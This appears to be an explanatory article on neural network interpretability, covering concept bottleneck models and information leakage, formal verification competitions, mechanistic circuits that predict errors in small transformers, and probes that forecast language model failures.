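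### Concepts as an intermediate step

A concept bottleneck model uses a list of concepts that people have named in advance. It estimates whether each one is present in an input, then predicts the class from those estimates. To identify a bird, for example, it might estimate whether the wings are black and whether the bird is medium-sized. If the second stage is linear, a reader can check its weights as in any other linear model.

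The design also helps to locate errors. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how a user can replace an estimated concept with the correct value and rerun the prediction. If the model predicted black wings for a bird with brown ones, and correcting this gives the right species, the fault was in recognising the concept. If every concept is correct and the species is still wrong, the fault is in the second stage or the list of concepts is incomplete.

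This diagnosis assumes that the number for "black wings" contains information only about black wings. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a network on handwritten digits with just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A second network then predicted from the two concept probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so if the probabilities had contained information only about their concepts, the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

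This happens because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. A 9 might get a probability of 0.1 of being a 4, and a 0 might get 0.001, because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The second network can use such differences to tell digits apart. Researchers call this "information leakage."

In another test, an input was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, each with a probability of one half. The model had concept outputs for only two of them. If both known concepts are true, the answer is certainly positive, and if neither is, it is certainly negative. If only one is true, the third concept decides. Half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases are of this kind, so a random positive and a random negative both are with probability ¼, and the model can then only guess which is which. The best possible AUC from the two true values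 is therefore

¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875

The model reached 0.999, so its two outputs must have carried information about the third concept. Its weights also did not accurately reflect how much the known concepts mattered. Someone who read them would not know that a concept missing from the list had determined half of the cases.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled output to hold the missing information and, in another test, removing the correlations between concepts, but neither fully prevented leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that leakage is impossible by definition if the model learns the concepts separately from the task and rounds each one to yes or no. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data. The disagreement is partly about the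 definition of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), for example, defines it as information about the answer that is in the probabilities but not in the rounded values, so information revealed by the rounded values doesn't count.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a number to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other things. During training, they penalize any encoded information that isn't relevant to the concept.

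### Whether to remove the hidden information

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model trained to prevent leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that had the same concepts and 500 additional unlabelled numbers. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well.

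Training penalized the second model for wrong answers when the true concepts were filled in, which encouraged it to use them. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point. Without the penalty, they shared 2.0. With the penalty, a reader can therefore learn much the same about the role of the named concepts from either model.

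However, the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy came with 500 unnamed numbers. When one of them causes an error, reading the concepts won't reveal it. The model without leakage makes about twice as many errors, but a reader has a better chance of tracing them to a concept or a weight. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the leaky model's explanations are partial, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. For a hospital that mainly wants fewer errors, the leaky model is the better choice, as long as the hospital uses recorded mistakes to look for failures that the concepts don't explain.

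According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers working with images increasingly use large pretrained models to propose concepts instead of asking experts to define and label them. The paper replaces the list of concepts with a written caption and trains a separate classifier on the caption alone. A person can read everything the classifier receives, but can't see how the captioning stage turned the image into words.

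### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models. A survey from April 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, warns that a bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards information that the chosen concepts don't cover.

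The company Guide Labs has since built a much larger example. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A separate program labelled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model's last layer, a concept module splits the network's internal state h into three parts:

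h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts take their names from the library. The model learns the unknown concepts by itself, and the residual is what remains. The last layer is linear, so the score of each possible next word is also an exact sum of contributions from these three parts.

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so its exactness doesn't show that the concepts explain much. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the share of each score that comes from concepts, ignoring signs, and report an average of 87.6%, which includes the unknown concepts. If the known concepts contribute 2 points to a score, the unknown ones 5 and the residual 1, the concept share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but only a quarter of the score comes from the known concepts.

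A concept's name can leave out part of what the concept encodes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model would report the concept's contribution correctly, but a reader looking for gender bias would not know to examine it. When another language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promoted, the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

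The developers report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their smaller experiments, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale, and all four interpretability measures improved. These measures cover how well the model detects concepts, how separate the known and unknown concepts are, how much the concepts contribute and how well their names fit. They don't test whether a reader can use the concepts to predict where the model will be wrong.

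Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters. It calculates its concepts from an internal state produced by layers in the other 96%, and those layers are as opaque as those in any other language model.

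## Reading a neural network's own computation to predict its errors

Someone who finds a wrongly labelled leaf in a small decision tree can tell in advance which patients it will misclassify. To do the same for a neural network, they must use the network's own computation rather than a surrogate model or a record of past mistakes. Researchers have done this for a few small networks.

### Too many regions to list

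Many networks consist of rectified linear units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a network with two such units rates a patient's risk from body temperature T:

score = 2 × max(0, T − 37.5) + 2 × max(0, 36 − T) − 3

If a score above zero means high risk, the whole network fits in a table:

| Temperature | Active unit | Score | Predicts high risk |
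|---|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | Second | 69 − 2T | Below 34.5 |
| 36 to 37.5 | Neither | −3 | Never |
| Above 37.5 | First | 2T − 78 | Above 39 |

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that every feed-forward network of rectified linear units divides its input space into regions. Within each region the same units are active, and the network is an ordinary linear model, whereas a decision tree gives one constant prediction per leaf. A doctor could check three of these regions as easily as three leaves.

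The difficulty is the number of regions. Each of n units can be on or off, so there are at most 2ⁿ combinations. Many of these can't occur, and *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) gives a tighter limit for a single layer of m units with d inputs:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. Three units with two inputs allow seven regions, because three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. A hundred units allow 5,051 regions with two inputs, but about 19 trillion with ten. Deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

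Exact counts are therefore limited to tiny networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counted every region in networks that recognise handwritten digits with only 22 units across two hidden layers. Other programs start in one region and move to its neighbours until they have covered an area. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions is hard in general.

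A single line crosses far fewer regions. According to *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. A program could therefore list every change in one patient's prediction as blood pressure rises and everything else stays fixed. This would give a doctor something like a shape function, but only for that patient.

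### What formal verification can prove

A program called a verifier can check whether a neural network meets a written requirement, as solvers do for trees, without listing all the regions. It calculates limits on each unit's output, layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when the limits are too loose.

Suppose we want to know whether the temperature network ever predicts high risk between 35 and 38.5 degrees. Each unit outputs between 0 and 1 in that range, so the score is at most 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. This limit doesn't settle the question, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which no temperature can cause. The verifier therefore splits the range at 37.5 degrees. The second unit is off above 37.5, and the first is off at or below it, so the score is at most 2 − 3 = −1 in both cases. This proves that the network never predicts high risk in this range. A large network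 may need a vast number of such splits.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did on a shared set of problems. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, up from 16 groups in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner settled 94% of the questions within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

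The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. Only 18 questions covered the largest network, and some of them allowed changes to just one pixel of an image. One group of problems was designed to test verifiers on vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its networks had at most 76,000 parameters, and Steerling-8B has about 100,000 times as many. Another group, with networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, also included vision transformers, but all its networks had only five inputs.

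Most questions also cover only a small neighbourhood of one known input. For example, a verifier may have to prove that a network will give a photograph the same class if no colour value changes by more than 2 steps out of 255. One network correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of test photographs, and the winning verifier could prove this stability for 66.0%. It ran out of time on 6.6%. For another network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% correct and 35.5% proved. These networks were specially trained to make such proofs possible.

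Some questions cover a much larger part of the input space. One group of questions is about whether a controlled system meets a safety condition in every state within given bounds. Answering these is close to searching a whole certification set. The networks in this group have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

Verifiers can be wrong. The competition recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed program that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A correct counterexample is only a single input, so someone still has to work out which other inputs fail for the same reason. Knowing how the network computes its answer can help.

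### Finding the parts that carry out a task

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure that a trained network follows. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that together carry out one task. They test a proposed circuit by ablating units, for example by replacing a unit's output with its average over many inputs, so that the output no longer carries information about the current input. If the network's answers get worse, the network was using that unit. If the network still does the task after they ablate everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient for the task.

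Circuits in ordinary networks are hard to read because each unit has many connections and often takes part in several tasks. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Unlike the networks with a sparse last layer, these were sparse throughout. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For 20 simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

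One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. In the circuit, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which fetches information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The network then outputs the matching mark.

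The researchers also linked a sparse network to an ordinary one so they could translate a change in one into a change in the other. When they altered the signal for a double mark to resemble the signal for a single mark, the ordinary network became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark.

This circuit explains correct answers. To predict errors, a reader needs a circuit whose procedure falls short of the task.

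### Carries that start too far away

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a circuit of this kind in a one-layer transformer trained to add two five-digit numbers. The network outputs the answer from left to right, so it must compute whether a digit receives a carry before it outputs the lower digits that produce the carry.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, its three attention heads look at three columns: the digit's own column and the next two to the right. The network adds the two digits in its own column. It adds 1 if the next column sums to 10 or more, or if the next column sums to exactly 9 and the one after that sums to 10 or more. This is enough for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555:

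| Column | Sum of digits | Carry the network finds | Digit it writes | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | None, since the next two columns sum to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | None needed | 0 | 0 |

This procedure gives 0 instead of 1,000 because the carry starts in the units column, too far away to affect the thousands digit. The failure region consists of additions in which two neighbouring columns each sum to 9 and a carry reaches them from the right.

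Such questions are rare. With random digits, a column sums to 9 with probability 0.1 and to 10 or more with probability 0.45. The thousands digit should therefore be wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45% of questions. A test of 200 random questions would include no such question about 41% of the time.

Ablation supported part of this account. When Quirke and Barez ablated the head that handles a digit's own column, the average loss on questions without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to about 0.08. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same weakness.

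The evidence for the errors is less precise than the prediction. Quirke and Barez report high loss on long carries but give no error rate. Their final loss is even lower for carries that pass through a 9 than for simple additions. However, that category mixes short carries with long ones, and Quirke and Barez call the final losses by question type uninformative because the types differ so much in frequency.

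Knowing the failure region helped with the repair. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained networks of two or three layers with extra examples of long carries and, in subtraction, long borrows. Most of these networks correctly solved more than 99.999% of problems with numbers of 5 to 15 digits.

### An average in place of a count

Gao and colleagues found a less obvious failure in a sparse network. The task was to close a Python list with one bracket, or two if the list sits inside another list. A detector in the circuit is active at every opening bracket. One attention head averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and another makes the network output two brackets if the average is above a threshold.

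An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the threshold be 0.15 and count the text in tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
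| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two | One |

The circuit thus predicts that the network will fail on long nested lists and on simple lists that follow unmatched opening brackets. Gao and colleagues constructed inputs of both kinds, and the network made the predicted mistakes. On long lists, its errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may be using the same average, although a small network could have trouble with long lists for other reasons. Because the tests used constructed inputs, they don't show how often the failures would occur in ordinary code.

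Finding the circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked three tasks that looked simple. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, so someone who hadn't thought to check brackets would probably have missed the fault. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of equal ability, and the researchers do not expect them to match the best models.

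*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, tries to describe the inputs on which a single weight matters, much as the conditions on a path describe which patients reach a leaf. It tests each description by ablating the weight, which should worsen performance on the inputs that the description covers and leave it unchanged on the others. By this standard, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable in sparse transformers, but not in ordinary networks. Knowing the inputs on which a weight matters doesn't show whether the network's answers on them are right.

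### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit by studying inputs like those in the training data, and a network may work differently on other inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that judge strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree on "())(", which has two of each bracket but doesn't nest them properly.

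All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Some rejected nearly all of 1,000 new strings like "())(", as the nesting rule requires, while others accepted nearly all of them. Accuracy on familiar strings therefore did not predict which networks would fail on the new ones.

In some networks, a head's attention on familiar strings distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Li and colleagues found a similar result in 79 networks that turn English statements into questions.

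Ablation showed that many of these heads do not carry out the nesting rule, even though they predict its presence. The researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. In networks whose heads always attended to the misplaced closing brackets, accuracy on the new strings fell, as expected. In networks with a more common kind of head, whose focus depends on how the string ends, accuracy rose, which means those heads had been hindering the rule.

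Ablation on familiar data was also a poor guide to what a part does on new data. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. A researcher could ablate a head, see little change in accuracy on familiar strings, and wrongly conclude that the head never matters.

Some one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, a failure that tests on familiar data could not reveal. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar inputs.

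Reading the networks' computation predicted their behaviour, but under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the two candidate rules in advance. They could also compare hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings they had measured, which a hospital with only one network could not do.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should make predictions that can turn out wrong. Its example is machine translation, where a network may represent a person's gender directly or use their profession as a stand-in. Both explanations can pass repeated tests on the original data. Researchers can only decide between them by trying inputs for which the two explanations predict different translations.

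### Warning signs inside language models

In much of the recent work on large language models, researchers fit a probe instead of tracing a procedure step by step. A probe is usually a small linear model that takes the network's internal signals as features and estimates the chance of a wrong answer. Researchers train it, like an error tree, on answers already marked right or wrong.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared internal signals that play a known causal role in a task with signals chosen without regard to their role. On unfamiliar inputs, the causal signals better predicted which answers would be correct. This doesn't contradict the bracket experiments, because predicting whether one answer is correct is a different problem from predicting which rule a whole network will follow.

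Probes can also predict a model's success before it has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes this way on mathematics and programming problems. The difficulty they measured differed systematically from human difficulty, so a person couldn't simply guess which problems the model would get wrong.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports how well a probe predicts failure in models that receive corrupted text. Across five models, the probe's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.80. The 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk contained between 16% and 33% of the failures, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Between 58% and 77% of those high-risk inputs did fail. These figures imply that the models failed on roughly 17% to 47% of all inputs, so no method could have caught every failure by flagging only 10%.

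Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. The test mixed inputs with different amounts of corruption, and the probe did almost as well at the first layer as at later ones. The probe may therefore mostly detect how corrupted the text is, which a much simpler measure might also do.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) uses stronger baselines. It compares probes with simple rules that raise an alarm while a model is writing, for example when the text repeats itself. For a model called Apertus, the results were:

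| Alarm | AUC for identifying failed responses | Score for early alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Response reaches a length limit | 0.999 | 0 |
| Repeated phrase | 0.997 | 0.30 |
| Repetition within recent text | 0.982 | 0.41 |
| Probe | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| Adapted probe | 0.999 | 0.80 |

A length limit identified failed responses as well as the probes did. Even random alarms had an AUC of 0.89, presumably because failed responses are longer and collect more alarms. The probes' advantage was in raising alarms early, where they scored about twice as high as the best repetition rule, with a similar false alarm rate of around 10%.

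*Wrong Before Right* (2026) comes closer to predicting errors from a mechanism. It finds that language models sometimes favour a wrong answer in their earlier layers and correct it in the last ones. An ordinary test doesn't detect this because the final answer is right. The strength of this temporary preference predicted which questions a model would get wrong after researchers removed or simplified some of its layers to compress it. It did not predict the errors caused by quantization, which stores every weight less precisely. A plausible explanation is that removing late layers removes the correction, while quantization affects the whole network.

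Except for this last result, these methods score an input that somebody already has. A hospital could use such a score to decide whether to refer a case to a doctor, but the score doesn't describe a failure region. For example, nobody could tell from a probe's weights that the network will fail on long nested lists.

### Conditions that the successes share

The addition and bracket networks were small, and the researchers had chosen a narrow task for each before examining it. In both tasks, a short program can calculate the correct answer for every input. The networks' procedures were also short, so the researchers could compare them directly with the tasks and see where they differ. The addition network uses only the two columns to the right to work out a carry, but a carry can come from further away. The bracket network takes an average where the task needs a count.

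In medical prediction, there is no known answer to check a circuit against. Someone who found a circuit that lowers the risk score for pneumonia patients with asthma would need the same outside knowledge to recognize the error that readers of the printed rule needed in the 1990s.

Large language models lack a short procedure that can be read to predict their errors. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and suggest that researchers may need automated tools to interpret them. They also accept that such models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

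Even for small networks, the value of reading a circuit depends on whether ordinary testing would have found the same failures. Anyone testing a program that adds would try 99,999 + 1, which exposes the problem with long carries. Stray brackets in a comment are also a fairly obvious test for a program that handles code. The long nested list is the best argument for reading the circuit, because a tester who knew only the task would have no reason to expect a list's length to affect how many brackets close it. A fair comparison would give a tester who can't see the circuit the same amount of time, one day, to look for failures.
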